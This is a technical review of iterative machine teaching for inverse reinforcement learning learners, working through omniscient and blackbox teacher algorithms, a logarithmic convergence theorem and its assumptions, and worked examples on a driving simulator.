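Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the difficulty of an example. For inputs of length 1, it equals the learner's squared prediction error in linear regression and the squared probability of a wrong label in logistic regression. It depends on the learner's current weights but not on the target. Yengera and colleagues' "difficulty score" is a different quantity. The inner product ⟨λ_t − λ*, g⟩ is the usefulness of the example. It is large when the gradient is long and the step points towards the target.

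A teacher has reason to avoid difficult examples because they make the learner take long steps, which can overshoot. Suppose the learner has a single weight λ and predicts y = λx, and the teacher shows examples with y = λ*x. The gradient is (λ − λ*)x², so each example multiplies the learner's error by 1 − ηx². An example with x = 2 is four times as useful as one with x = 1, but 16 times as difficult.

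| Step size | Error after x = 1 | Error after x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 of the old error | 0.6 of the old error |
| 1 | zero | three times the old error, on the other side |

The harder example is better with the small step size, but with the large one it makes things much worse, while the easier example takes the learner straight to the target. The score multiplies difficulty by η² and usefulness by 2η, where η is the step size, so halving η halves the importance of difficulty relative to usefulness.

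Because many training procedures shrink the step size over time, Liu and colleagues infer that a teacher should start with easy examples and move on to hard ones. They expect the same shift with a fixed step size, because gradients tend to be large at first and small near the target. This second argument is weaker, since usefulness also shrinks as the learner approaches the target. In the one-weight example, both terms are proportional to the squared error, so the best x is the same throughout.

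### Tests on classifiers

Liu and colleagues first tested the rule on artificial data, teaching one regression model and two classification models. For classification, they drew 1,000 points per class from two overlapping clouds in ten dimensions. With a step size of 0.0001, the omniscient teacher brought all three models to the target faster than random examples did.

The researchers then gave the learner every example the teacher had picked, but in random order. The learner progressed more slowly than with the teacher's own sequence, so the order contributed to the gain. In a separate test with points on a circle, the shuffled selection still did better than random examples from the full pool, so the choice of examples mattered too.

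In the handwritten-digit experiment, the learner had to tell 0 from 1, or 3 from 5, using 24 features. The omniscient teacher again taught the fastest. It picked easy images first and harder ones later, which fits the easy-to-hard argument, but the trade-off between the two terms probably doesn't explain this order. The step size was 0.001, so the score multiplied difficulty by 0.000001 and usefulness by 0.002. Difficulty could have affected the choice only if the gradients were hundreds of times longer than the remaining distance to the target.

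A larger test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Three neural networks with 6, 9 and 12 convolutional layers reached accuracies of 83.5%, 86.1% and 87.2% after ordinary training. The omniscient teacher then taught the last layer of the smallest network from scratch, using the ordinarily trained layer as its target, and needed fewer steps than random teaching. Across the teachers in this test, the taught layers could end up more accurate on new images than the original layer, which suggests that being closer to the target parameters does not always mean being more accurate.

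The last test used video from head cameras worn by four one-year-olds playing with ten toys. The teacher tended to show the same toy many times in a row, much as the infants looked at one toy for a long stretch. Liu and colleagues judged this similarity by eye. One toy, a frog, accounts for 2,108 of the 3,992 labelled frames.

How much a teacher gains also depends on which examples it may show. With a pool of 30 points, a teacher who could invent any example did best. A teacher who could only blend points from the pool did equally well when the points had two features, but much worse when they had 70, because blends of 30 points can't produce every direction in 70 dimensions. A teacher who could stretch or shrink single points did better than one who had to use them as they were. An IRL teacher has the least freedom because it can't invent or stretch demonstrations.

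### From a policy to a parameter

The rule requires target weights, but an IRL teacher starts with a policy. Kamalaruban and colleagues therefore replace the task of teaching the policy with that of teaching a parameter λ*. They also prove that learners with weights close to λ* earn nearly the same reward as a learner with weights λ*.

The teacher's own reward weights won't do as λ*, because the learner acts by softmax. For linear rewards, the teacher instead looks for the weights that make its own behaviour most probable under a softmax policy:

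λ* = argmax_λ E[Σ_t γ^t log π_λ(a_t|s_t)]

The expectation is over the teacher's runs. This is the same fitting problem the learner faces, but the teacher solves it in advance with unlimited data. At the maximum, the softmax policy has the same feature counts as the teacher, so both earn the same reward.

A teacher who can't compute the expectation exactly can estimate it from sample runs. With d features, at least (2d/κ²) log(2d/δ) runs keep the reward gap below ‖w‖κ/(1 − γ) with probability 1 − δ, where κ is the allowed error in the feature counts. In the first driving experiment, d is 8 and ‖w‖ is 12.5. If γ is 0.99, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.5 (half the penalty for hitting a stone) with 95% confidence takes about 577 million runs. This is a worst-case figure, and on 40 short roads the teacher can calculate the feature counts exactly. The learner never sees the sample runs, so they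 don't count towards the teaching effort.

There is a gap in the argument that λ* exists. Kamalaruban and colleagues cite a result that the fitting problem has a unique solution with exactly the teacher's reward. On a T4 road alone it has no finite solution, since a lower grass weight always improves the fit. The same happens with any feature that the teacher always avoids and the learner could reach. Fortunately, the teacher only needs a λ* that is good enough, and one exists as long as the cap on the length of λ is not too tight. The loss of reward on a T4 road, compared with the teacher, falls quickly:

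| Learner's grass weight | Reward lost |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.79 |
| −5 | 0.19 |
| −10 | 0.015 |

The choice of target parameter is partly arbitrary. If the teacher aims for −10 and the learner is already at −15, the learner drives slightly better than the target requires, yet the teacher measures an error of 5. This can harm teaching when the reward is non-linear. Yengera and colleagues say the omniscient teacher did poorly in one of their driving tests because it tried to force the learner towards one fixed parameter.

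### Choosing the road

With a target in hand, the teacher applies the same score to demonstrations. At each round it looks for the start state s and trajectory ξ that minimise

η²‖g‖² − 2η⟨λ_t − λ*, g⟩, where g = μ(π_λt, s) − μ(ξ)

Here g is the gap between the feature counts the learner expects from s and those of the demonstration. Kamalaruban and colleagues call the resulting algorithm OMNITEACHER. A demonstration is difficult if it differs greatly from what the learner would have done, and useful if the difference corrects wrong weights.

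In the earlier example of the blank learner on the T4 road, the step size is 0.1 and the target grass weight is −5. The learner expects a grass count of 4.28 and the teacher's count is zero, so g is 4.28. The difficulty is 18.3, the usefulness is 21.4 and the score is −4.10, so the squared distance to the target falls from 25 to 20.9. On an empty T0 road, neither driver meets any feature, so g and the score are both zero. Roads the learner has already mastered also score close to zero, which is why an omniscient teacher gives few demonstrations on them.

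If the same start can lead to several trajectories by chance, the teacher may choose the one with the lowest score. Every candidate is a real run of the teacher's policy, but the chosen one may not be representative. The formula ignores the cap on the length of λ. This is harmless because λ* lies within the cap, so shrinking an overlong vector back to the limit never moves it further from λ*.

To evaluate the formula, the teacher must know:

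- the transition probabilities and the discount factor, which the learner also knows
- the learner's features and the form of its reward function
- how the learner plans, so that the teacher can work out the learner's expected feature counts from every start state
- the learner's update rule and its step size for the coming round
- the learner's current weights λ_t
- the target λ*, which the teacher computes for itself.

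The teacher needs to know the learner's weights λ_t as well as its policy. With a linear reward, the policy and the features determine g and hence a demonstration's difficulty, but its usefulness also depends on λ_t. The teacher can't always infer λ_t from the policy, because different weights can produce the same policy. A teacher who knows the initial weights can compute later ones by simulating the learner.

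*Assisted Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an early workshop paper by Kamalaruban, Mittal and colleagues, gives an example of the lessons this rule produces. The learner had already trained on T0 to T5. The teacher began with only T7, the road with a high-occupancy lane, and later mixed in T6, the road with pedestrians. The paper describes this as moving from an easier task to a harder one, since the special lane covers half the cells of T7 while pedestrians occupy only a tenth of those in T6. By the formula's definition, though, T7 is probably the more difficult road at first, because a learner who doesn't mind the special lane spends much of its time there. The teacher picks T7 because the resulting long gradient makes it useful.

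### Two rounds by hand

A small example shows how the two terms affect the teacher's choice. Suppose there are two features, the step size is 1, and λ_t − λ* = (1, 2), so the squared distance to the target is 5. The teacher can choose from three lanes. For simplicity, the example holds the gradients fixed, although a real learner's gradients change after every update.

| Lane | Gradient | Difficulty | Usefulness, round 1 | Score, round 1 | Usefulness, round 2 | Score, round 2 |
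|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| B | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 1.0 | −1.75 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| C | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.18 | 0.9 | −1.62 | 0.75 | −1.32 |

In round 1 the teacher picks lane B, which corrects the feature with the larger error. The difference from the target becomes (1, 1.5), and the squared distance drops by 1.75 to 3.25.

In round 2, lanes B and C are equally useful. The teacher picks lane C because its shorter gradient gives it a lower difficulty. This reduces the difference to (0.7, 1.2) and the squared distance to 1.93.

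### The cost of looking one step ahead

The teacher in this example considers only the next step, so the learner can get stuck short of the target. In rounds 3 to 5 the teacher picks C, B and C, which leaves a difference of (0.1, 0.1). Showing any lane would now move the learner further from the target, so the learner gets no closer than 0.14. A teacher who planned ahead could have reached the target exactly in six demonstrations by showing lane A twice and lane B four times. A real learner's gradients and step size may shrink near the target, which would reduce this problem, but the greedy rule doesn't prevent it.

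It isn't obvious that a greedy teacher beats a random one over a whole lesson. Liu and colleagues prove that the greedy teacher is never slower if, whenever one learner is closer to the target than another, it is still at least as close after each receives its best next example.

Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, measured how many extra examples a greedy teacher can use. They treated teaching as a steering problem, like finding the fastest route for a vehicle, and computed the shortest lessons they could for a linear regression learner with two weights. In three tasks, the greedy teacher needed 219, 241 and 310 examples, while the computed lessons needed 151, 153 and 259. The gap grew much larger in a series of tasks whose starting and target weights were further from the origin. The comparison also includes a teacher who always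 moves the weights in a straight line towards the target.

| Start and target | Shortest lesson found | Straight line | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) to (2, 0) | 148 | 161 | 233 |
| (0, 2) to (4, 0) | 221 | 330 | 721 |
| (0, 4) to (8, 0) | 292 | 867 | 2,667 |
| (0, 8) to (16, 0) | 346 | 2,849 | 10,581 |

The greedy teacher made quick progress at first but led the learner to a region where it could take only short steps towards the target. The better route looked less direct but kept the steps long. These ratios don't carry over to driving lessons, because Lessard and colleagues let the teacher invent both inputs and answers. The same problem could still occur there, since the steps an IRL learner can take also depend on its current weights.

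The greedy rule is useful because it takes little computation. With 40 roads and a lesson of 20 demonstrations, there are about 10³² possible sequences of roads, but a greedy teacher compares only 40 roads for each demonstration, or 800 in all. Lessard and colleagues also warn that small numerical errors build up when a teacher follows a fixed sequence computed in advance, so the teacher would need some way of correcting for them.

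Even the greedy search becomes expensive with a large pool of examples. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis*, acknowledge both this cost and the fact that greedy selection can be far from optimal. Their solution to the cost is to pick inputs at random and invent the answers. For linear regression, the best invented answer is

(1 − k) × the learner's prediction + k × the target's prediction, where k = 1/(η‖x‖²)

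With a step size of 0.1 and an input of length 1, k is 10. If the learner predicts 0 and the correct answer is 1, the teacher gives 10 as the answer. An IRL teacher can't exaggerate like this, because it would need demonstrations that its own policy never produces.

### Why not hand over the weights?

A teacher who knows all this about a learner could often copy λ* into its memory instead of choosing demonstrations. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) discusses this objection to machine teaching in general and replies that examples are sometimes the only way to teach. For example, a geologist who can sort rocks into three kinds cannot transfer that skill directly to a student, and so must choose good samples to show.

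This is a good argument for teaching by example but a weaker one for omniscience, because the geologist can't see the student's current weights either. The formula can still work with estimated values. In *Iterative Machine Teaching without Teachers*, Yang and Baba (2020) estimated both the target and each student's weights from exam answers, then used the same score to pick examples. In their simulations, this mainly helped weaker students in groups that also had strong ones. In one test, it made the strongest students worse.

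A more realistic example of an omniscient teacher is an attacker who wants to corrupt a learning system. The attacker may know the system's algorithm and be able to feed it data, but have no access to its memory. In this attack, called data poisoning, λ* represents the behaviour the attacker wants. Kamalaruban and colleagues conclude from their proof of fast teaching that the MCE-IRL learner is vulnerable to such attacks.

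That conclusion applies to an attacker who can demonstrate the bad policy to the learner. An attacker who can only select from genuine demonstrations of good driving is far more limited. Attackers also usually want to avoid detection, so Zhu and colleagues' version of the attacker's problem includes a penalty for altering the data. OMNITEACHER has no such penalty, so its demonstrations might be easy to detect.

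For a cooperative learner, the omniscient teacher serves mainly as a benchmark for teachers with less information. Kamalaruban and colleagues also suggest using it to evaluate learners that request their own demonstrations. Other teachers can outperform it because it looks only one step ahead and aims for λ* rather than reward. In their driving experiment, the blackbox teacher did better on T7.

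## The logarithmic guarantee and what it assumes

Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an omniscient teacher needs only on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations to bring the learner's reward within ε of the teacher's. Choosing each demonstration greedily does not by itself guarantee that a small number will be enough.

Logarithmic growth is slow. If the first tenfold cut in error takes 20 demonstrations, each further tenfold cut takes another 20, so errors of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 take 20, 40 and 60 demonstrations. If the number of demonstrations grew in proportion to 1/ε instead, the same errors would take 20, 200 and 2,000. The guarantee is therefore strong, provided that its conditions are realistic.

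### Two results about examples

The theorem builds on two results that Liu and colleagues proved for regression and classification. One is the guarantee, already described, that a greedy teacher is never slower than a random one if, of any two learners, the one closer to the target stays at least as close as the other. They call this condition teaching monotonicity.

The proof compares the two teachers round by round. Both start with the same learner, so after one example the greedy teacher's learner is at least as close to the target. After that the two learners differ, and monotonicity ensures that the greedy teacher's learner has not reached a state from which no example helps much. It therefore stays at least as close to the target in later rounds.

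This argument holds whether the other teacher is random or has planned the best possible lesson, so wherever monotonicity holds, no teacher can beat the greedy one. Liu and colleagues show that it holds for squared loss when the teacher may show any input up to a fixed length. Monotonicity must fail in the regression tasks of Lessard and colleagues, because planned lessons there were shorter than greedy ones. Those tasks capped the size of the answers as well as the inputs, so how far an example could move the learner depended on where the learner was. Kamalaruban and colleagues don't check whether monotonicity holds for demonstrations.

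The other result gives a rate, for a teacher who may invent examples. Suppose the learner has weights λ and the target is λ*. The teacher constructs an input x = c(λ − λ*), which points along the learner's error. A linear model's gradient always points along the input, so the learner's step runs along the straight line through λ and λ*. If every step removes at least a fraction q of the error, and never more than all of it, then t examples leave at most (1 − q)^t of the original error. To come within ε of the target, the learner needs at most

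log(‖λ₁ − λ*‖/ε) / log(1/(1 − q))

examples. In the earlier example with a single weight, a step size of 0.1 and x = 1, each example removes a tenth of the error. It takes 66 examples to reduce the error to a thousandth and 132 to reduce it to a millionth.

Liu and colleagues call a loss function exponentially teachable if a teacher can always construct such examples. Any loss whose curvature stays between two positive limits qualifies. They also prove that the hinge and logistic losses used in classification qualify if the target weights have length at most 1.

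The proof for logistic loss relies on the teacher labelling every input it invents −1, even if the target weights would label it +1. Suppose a learner with one weight has overshot to 3 when the target is 1. Every correctly labelled example pushes the weight further up, so the teacher has to mislabel one to bring it back down. IRL teachers can't do this because they may show only their own behaviour.

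A third theorem covers a teacher who can rescale inputs from a fixed pool. How fast the learner converges depends on the "pool volume", V. When inputs are scaled to the same length as the learner's error, V is the worst-case cosine of the angle between that error and the best-aligned input. If V is 1, some input always points exactly along the error. If the teacher chooses the ideal scale at every step, the theorem's formula implies that at most √(1 − V²) of the learner's distance from the target remains after each example.

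The paper gives no worked example, but a simple one shows that the formula can overestimate how many examples the teacher needs. With eight features and one input per feature, V is 1/√8, or about 0.35, and by the formula, 104 examples are enough for a thousandfold reduction. Under squared loss the teacher needs only eight, because each example can eliminate the error on one feature.

### The theorem for demonstrations

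Kamalaruban and colleagues adapted this argument to a teacher who can neither invent nor stretch its examples. They split the gradient of the demonstration shown in round t into two parts:

g_t = b_t(λ_t − λ*) − δ_t

The first part points along the learner's error and moves the learner toward the target. The second part, δ_t, is the remainder. A teacher is Δ_max-rich if in every round it has a demonstration for which b_t is between 0 and 1/η_t and the length of δ_t is at most Δ_max. If b_t equals 1/η_t and δ_t is zero, the learner reaches the target in one update.

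The theorem has four premises:

1. The learner can represent some λ* whose softmax policy earns within ε/2 of the teacher's reward.
2. The teacher knows this λ*.
3. The learner's reward function is smooth, so that moving the weights by a distance x changes the reward for any state and action by at most mx, for some constant m.
4. The teacher is Δ_max-rich for a particular, very small Δ_max.

If all four hold, on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations bring the learner's reward within ε of the teacher's.

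The first half of the proof tracks the weights. Substituting the gradient into the learner's update gives

λ_{t+1} − λ* = (1 − η_t b_t)(λ_t − λ*) + η_t δ_t

Each round therefore shrinks the old error by a factor of 1 − η_t b_t and adds a new error of η_t δ_t. Let β be the smallest value of η_t b_t over the whole lesson, η_max the largest step size, and z the cap on the length of λ. Kamalaruban and colleagues square both sides, bound the terms and take the square root again, which gives

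‖λ_{t+1} − λ*‖ ≤ (1 − β)‖λ_t − λ*‖ + √(η_max (4(1 − β)z + 1) Δ_max)

The old error shrinks geometrically. The new errors also shrink in later rounds, so together they never exceed the square root divided by β. If the weights must end up within ε′ of the target, the proof gives half of this distance to each source of error. The new errors stay below ε′/2 if

Δ_max = ε′²β² / (4η_max (4(1 − β)z + 1))

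and the original error falls below ε′/2 after

T = log(2‖λ₁ − λ*‖/ε′) / log(1/(1 − β))

demonstrations.

The second half turns a distance between weights into a difference in reward. If two sets of weights are a distance x apart, the learner's reward for any state and action differs by at most mx, and its long-run value by at most mx/(1 − γ). The two softmax policies must then be similar in every state. Small differences in policy can build up over a long drive, and the learner may pay for every resulting change in where it goes, so two more factors of 1/(1 − γ) appear. With R as the largest reward or penalty, the lemma reads

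|ν_λ − ν_λ′| ≤ R √(8m‖λ − λ′‖ / (1 − γ)⁵)

Setting the right-hand side to ε/2 gives the required accuracy in the weights:

ε′ = (1 − γ)⁵ε² / (32mR²)

Since ε′ depends on the square of ε, log(1/ε′) grows only twice as fast as log(1/ε), and the lesson gets only moderately longer. The richness requirement tightens much faster, because Δ_max shrinks with the square of ε′ and hence with the fourth power of ε.

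### How precise the demonstrations must be

Kamalaruban and colleagues don't put numbers into these formulas, so this example uses a discount factor of 0.99, eight features, a largest penalty of 10 (for hitting a pedestrian), and a tolerance ε of 1 (the penalty for hitting one stone). With a linear reward and yes-or-no features, m is √8, and the weights must come within 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the target.

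Much of this strictness comes from the proof, and two changes remove a good deal of it. Neither is in the paper. The first is to apply the triangle inequality directly to the update, without squaring it. The new error in each round is then at most η_max Δ_max, and the condition on richness becomes

Δ_max = ε′β / (2η_max)

The second change concerns the lemma. Let M be mx/(1 − γ), and let D be the distance between the two policies in a given state, measured by adding up the differences in their action probabilities. The proof shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is at most M × D. It then replaces D with 1, which discards useful information. (It is also a slip, since D can be as large as 2 under the paper's definition.) The proof already uses Pinsker's inequality, by which D² is at most twice the divergence. Keeping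 D in place therefore gives D² ≤ 2MD, so D is at most 2M, and the rest of the proof leads to

|ν_λ − ν_λ′| ≤ 4mR‖λ − λ′‖ / (1 − γ)³

This bound is linear in the distance between the weights. The table compares the two versions, assuming a step size of 0.1, a β of 0.1, a cap of 20 and an initial distance of 10.

| | As published | With both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Required accuracy in the weights, ε′ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
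| Allowed deviation, Δ_max | 4 × 10⁻³² | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Change in Δ_max when ε is halved | 16 times smaller | 2 times smaller |
| Demonstrations needed | 334 | 212 |

A set of 40 roads is unlikely to meet even the less severe version. The theorem multiplies all feature counts by 1 − γ, so driving over one more cell of grass changes the grass count by about 0.01, which is about five million times the allowed deviation.

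Real tasks may need far less precision than the lemma requires. On the T4 road, changing the learner's grass weight from −5 to −10 changes its reward by less than 0.2. With the figures above, the published lemma allows the reward to change by about 10 million for the same distance between weights. The bound is this loose because it has to cover the worst possible task, in which a tiny change in the weights alters the whole drive, and the ten-cell T4 road is far from that case.

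### The easier premises

A suitable λ* often exists, even though the best fit may have no finite solution, as on the T4 road. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) describes the same problem in classification, where no finite weights minimize the logistic loss if a linear rule can separate the classes perfectly. The weights must grow without bound to drive the loss to zero. The theorem requires only weights that are good enough, but a smaller ε requires longer weights, so a fixed cap on their length limits how small ε can be.

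The form of the learner's reward function can also rule out a good λ*. On T8, where the true reward is non-linear, a learner with a linear reward made no progress with either the blackbox or the agnostic teacher, but a learner whose reward included squared terms did learn.

But those squared terms weaken the third premise, although it still holds. A linear reward is always smooth, with m equal to the square root of the number of features. The squared version changes faster when the weights are large, so its m depends on the cap. With eight features and a cap of 20, m could be as high as 320 instead of 2.8, which makes the published ε′ more than 100 times smaller and the guarantee even more demanding.

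The second premise, that the teacher knows λ*, is part of what makes the teacher omniscient. The theorem doesn't cover a teacher who has to estimate λ* or the learner's current weights during the lesson.

### Richness and lessons that teach one skill at a time

Richness is much harder to satisfy than the other premises, because a single demonstration has to correct all of the learner's errors in the right proportions. Good demonstrations often correct only some of them. For example, a demonstration on a T4 road teaches the learner about grass but not about pedestrians.

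A small example, which is not in the paper, shows the difficulty. The learner starts with an error of 1 on each of two features. The teacher has two lanes, and the gradient in each lane equals the learner's current error on one of the features. With a step size of 0.5, one demonstration in a lane halves the corresponding error. If the teacher alternates between the lanes, 20 demonstrations reduce the distance to the target about a thousandfold, which matches the geometric rate guaranteed by the theorem.

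However, the theorem doesn't apply to this lesson. The first gradient is (1, 0), while the error is (1, 1). The best split has b = 0.5 and leaves a deviation of length 0.71. For a guaranteed accuracy of 0.001 in the weights, even the relaxed condition would allow a deviation of at most 0.00025.

Richness is therefore sufficient for fast teaching but not necessary. Liu and colleagues' pool volume handles this case better because it measures an angle, so the deviation can be large while the error is large. A similar definition for demonstrations would probably cover many more lessons. Kamalaruban and colleagues don't report Δ_max or β for the driving simulator, so we can't tell whether their theorem explains the fast learning they observed there.

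### A constant that depends on the goal

Even when all the premises hold, the number of demonstrations may not grow logarithmically. The formula for T has log(1/(1 − β)) in the denominator, which is close to β when β is small, so T is then roughly 1/β times a logarithm. The log(1/ε) in the theorem is based on a constant β, but β is the slowest relative progress in any round of the lesson, and a more ambitious goal can make it smaller.

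The simplest possible demonstration is enough to show this. The example is not from the papers. A learner makes a single choice between two actions, so γ is 0 and nothing follows from the choice. The right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The learner has one weight, λ, which it adds to the value of the right action. Its softmax policy picks that action with probability

σ(λ) = 1/(1 + e^−λ)

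The teacher always picks the right action, so every demonstration has a feature count of 1, while the learner's expected count is σ(λ). With a step size of 1, each demonstration adds 1 − σ(λ) to λ. This increment equals the learner's error rate, so the updates shrink as the learner improves.

Starting from λ = 0, the learner needs 10 demonstrations to get its error rate below 0.1, about 100 to get it below 0.01, and about 1,000 to get it below 0.001. The number grows like 1/ε.

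The theorem is still correct. The teacher can choose as λ* the exact weight that the learner will have when its error rate first falls to ε/2. Every demonstration then moves the learner straight toward λ*, so the deviation is zero and all four premises hold. But near the end, the learner is still about 1 away from λ*, and each demonstration moves it by little more than ε. So β is about 0.013 when ε is 0.01 and about 0.0014 when ε is 0.001. The factor 1/β grows like 1/ε, which is much faster than the logarithm.

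No other teacher could do better here, because there is only one honest demonstration, and omniscient, batch and random teachers all show it.

The T4 road behaves the same way. With the step size of 0.1 used earlier, the blank learner's lost reward falls below 1 after 6 demonstrations, below 0.1 after about 90 and below 0.01 after about 990. A lesson of a few dozen demonstrations wouldn't reveal the problem, because early progress is quick.

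Results on ordinary classifiers fit this pattern. The two-action learner is a logistic regression with a single example, which a linear rule can classify correctly. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Srebro and Soudry (2018) proved that when a classifier learns from perfectly separable data with a fixed learning rate, its logistic loss falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps. The direction of the weight vector converges more slowly, with an error on the order of 1/log(t).

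The cause is the fixed step size. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly for Logistic Regression on Separable Data* (2023) proves that a variable learning rate makes the error decay exponentially. In the two-action example, suppose the learner divides its step size by its current error rate, so that each demonstration adds exactly 1 to λ:

| Error rate below | Fixed step size | Growing step size |
|---|---|---|
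| 0.1 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | about 100 | 5 |
| 0.001 | about 1,000 | 7 |

The theorem allows the step size to change from round to round, so it permits the growing steps. But the learner sets its own step size, and the teacher can influence only which demonstrations the learner sees. Larger steps also magnify any deviation, so in a task with several features the demonstrations would have to be even more precise.

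### A learner that can't stay on target

The opposite failure occurs when the target policy is uncertain. With the step size still 1, if the two actions are instead equally good and the teacher picks each half the time, the target becomes λ* = 0.

A learner at λ = 0 already behaves exactly like the teacher. But a single demonstration has a feature count of 1 if it shows the first action and 0 if it shows the second, while the learner expects 0.5. The next demonstration therefore moves λ to 0.5 or −0.5. A greedy teacher then tries to bring λ back to 0 but overshoots each time. Starting from 0.5, λ goes to −0.12, then 0.41, then −0.19, and eventually alternates between about 0.29 and −0.29. At that point the learner picks the first action 57% of the time after one demonstration and 43% after the next.

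With a fixed step size, no choice of demonstration can keep the learner at the target, although the teacher could end the lesson when the learner happens to be near it. The richness premise fails completely here. At the target, the term b_t(λ_t − λ*) is zero, so the whole gradient counts as deviation, and its length is always 0.5. Even the relaxed condition then gives no guarantee for any accuracy finer than 1.

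If the two actions are equally good, these swings don't reduce reward. But they violate the stricter criterion, which requires the learner to behave like the teacher, and they could reduce reward elsewhere if the same weight affects other choices.

Something similar can happen even if the teacher never acts at random. The usual λ* makes the learner's feature counts match the teacher's on average over all roads, but not on each road. On a T4 road, a softmax learner with these weights still has some chance of touching the grass, so another T4 demonstration lowers its grass weight past the target. Demonstrations on roads where the teacher crosses the grass to avoid a car can raise the weight again. These updates cancel on average, but the learner makes them one at a time.

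Smaller steps reduce this problem. With a step size of 0.1, the two-action learner swings by only about 0.025 to either side. But in the earlier example, where one action is always right, steps this small would make the lesson about ten times longer. The learner would need growing steps in that example and shrinking steps in this one, and a real task can contain choices of both kinds.

### Compared with a random teacher

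The theorem shows that an omniscient teacher can reach its goal quickly if every demonstration removes at least a fixed share of the remaining error and adds almost nothing in the wrong direction. This result depends mainly on the assumption that such demonstrations exist. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the length of the omniscient teacher's lesson, so it can't show that any other teacher is slower.

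Kamalaruban and colleagues describe the result as a potentially drastic speed-up over an agnostic teacher. They prove no bound for the agnostic teacher, and cite Liu and colleagues as showing an exponential improvement over random examples in regression and classification. Liu and colleagues claim this improvement, but their theorems don't prove a gap between teaching and random examples. The monotonicity theorem shows only that the greedy teacher is no slower, and the logarithmic bounds apply only to the omniscient teacher.

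The number of examples can also grow logarithmically under random teaching. For the earlier learner with a single weight and a step size of 0.1, an example with x = 1 leaves 0.9 of the error and one with x = 2 leaves 0.6. A greedy teacher always picks x = 2 and cuts the error a thousandfold in 14 examples. A teacher who picks either example with equal probability needs about 22. Both numbers grow with the logarithm of the required accuracy, so the greedy teacher's advantage is a constant factor of about 1.6.

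Similar reasoning applies to a fixed set of roads. If only one of the 40 roads is useful at any moment and the other 39 leave the learner unchanged, a random teacher needs about 40 times as many demonstrations as an omniscient one. That factor is large, but it is the same whether ε is 0.1 or 0.0001.

The gap between a random teacher and one that selects its demonstrations can widen as the required accuracy increases if demonstrations conflict, because the random teacher needs many of them to average out. For example, suppose a teacher takes one of two actions 70% of the time, and the learner averages what it sees. With randomly chosen runs, the typical error in the average after n runs is about 0.46/√n, so an error of 0.01 takes about 2,100 runs. A teacher that chooses which runs to show can match the 70% exactly with ten runs, seven of one kind and three of the other. Unlike this learner,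 which averages all its demonstrations, the sequential MCE-IRL learner with a fixed step size would keep oscillating around the target.

The evidence that omniscient teaching is faster for IRL learners therefore comes from experiments. In the main driving test, which Kamalaruban and colleagues averaged over ten runs, the learner's weights approached λ* fastest with the omniscient teacher, followed by the blackbox teacher and then the agnostic one. No theorem covers the blackbox teacher. Zayanov and colleagues leave convergence open for their own teacher, who sees only one of the learner's trajectories per round. But Yengera and colleagues offer a logarithmic guarantee for a teacher who doesn't know the update rule.

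## Choosing demonstrations without knowing the update rule

A teacher who can see how the learner drives but doesn't know its update rule can still compute g, the part of the omniscient formula that measures the gap between the learner's expected feature counts and those of a demonstration. But the teacher can't compute the demonstration's usefulness, ⟨λ_t − λ*, g⟩, because it doesn't know the learner's weights or step size, and the learner may not take gradient steps at all.

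Researchers have proposed two ways to choose demonstrations without knowing the learner's update rule. Kamalaruban and colleagues' BBOXTEACHER uses the true reward. Yengera and colleagues compare how likely the teacher and the learner are to take the demonstrated actions. Both methods require the learner's policy, which a real teacher would have to estimate by testing the learner.

### The largest gap in reward

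BBOXTEACHER picks the demonstration whose reward differs most from what the learner would expect to earn from the same start. For each start state s and each trajectory ξ that the teacher's policy can produce from s, the teacher multiplies the true reward of every state by the difference in discounted visits between learner and demonstration, adds up the results and takes the absolute value. With a linear reward this comes to

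|⟨w, g⟩|

which is how Yengera and colleagues write the rule in a footnote.

For example, suppose a learner has not yet learned anything about grass or high-occupancy lanes, and the teacher can choose between a T4 road, with grass in the right lane, and a T7 road, with a high-occupancy lane on the right and no police. On either road the learner's expected count is 4.28, as in the earlier T4 example, and the teacher's is zero. Each high-occupancy cell lowers the reward by 1 and each grass cell by 0.5, so the reward gap is 4.28 on T7 and 2.14 on T4, and the teacher starts with T7. If the learner is the MCE-IRL learner with a step size of 0.1, the teacher shows T7 six times before switching to T4, which reduces the gap on T7 to 1.97.

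The quantity −⟨w, g⟩ equals the usefulness of a demonstration for a learner whose weights are all zero and whose target is w. BBOXTEACHER therefore makes the same choice as an omniscient teacher would if it used the learner's true policy, incorrectly set the learner's weights to zero, and treated the learner's steps as too small to overshoot.

Because it uses the true reward, BBOXTEACHER has the advantage of ignoring mistakes that don't reduce that reward, such as a learner's needless dislike of police, a feature whose true weight is 0. An omniscient teacher would use demonstrations to correct that weight. But if the goal is for the learner to behave like the teacher, it is a drawback that BBOXTEACHER may leave the mistake in place.

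The absolute value can make BBOXTEACHER choose a bad demonstration when chance affects the outcome. Suppose the learner expects to lose 2 from some start, while the teacher usually loses nothing but loses 10 on one unlucky run. The gap is 2 for an ordinary run and 8 for the unlucky one, so BBOXTEACHER would show the unlucky run, and the learner's update would favour whatever went wrong. Without the absolute value, the teacher would pick the ordinary run. This should seldom matter in the driving simulator, where chance affects the outcome only when a driver steers off the edge of the road.

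### Difficulty scores

Yengera and colleagues define the difficulty score of a demonstration as one divided by the probability that a policy takes the actions shown:

Ψ_π(ξ) = 1 / Π_t π(a_t|s_t)

A demonstration is more difficult for a driver who would have been less likely to do the same thing. Like Liu and colleagues' ‖g‖², this difficulty depends on how far the learner's behaviour is from the demonstration, but the two are different quantities.

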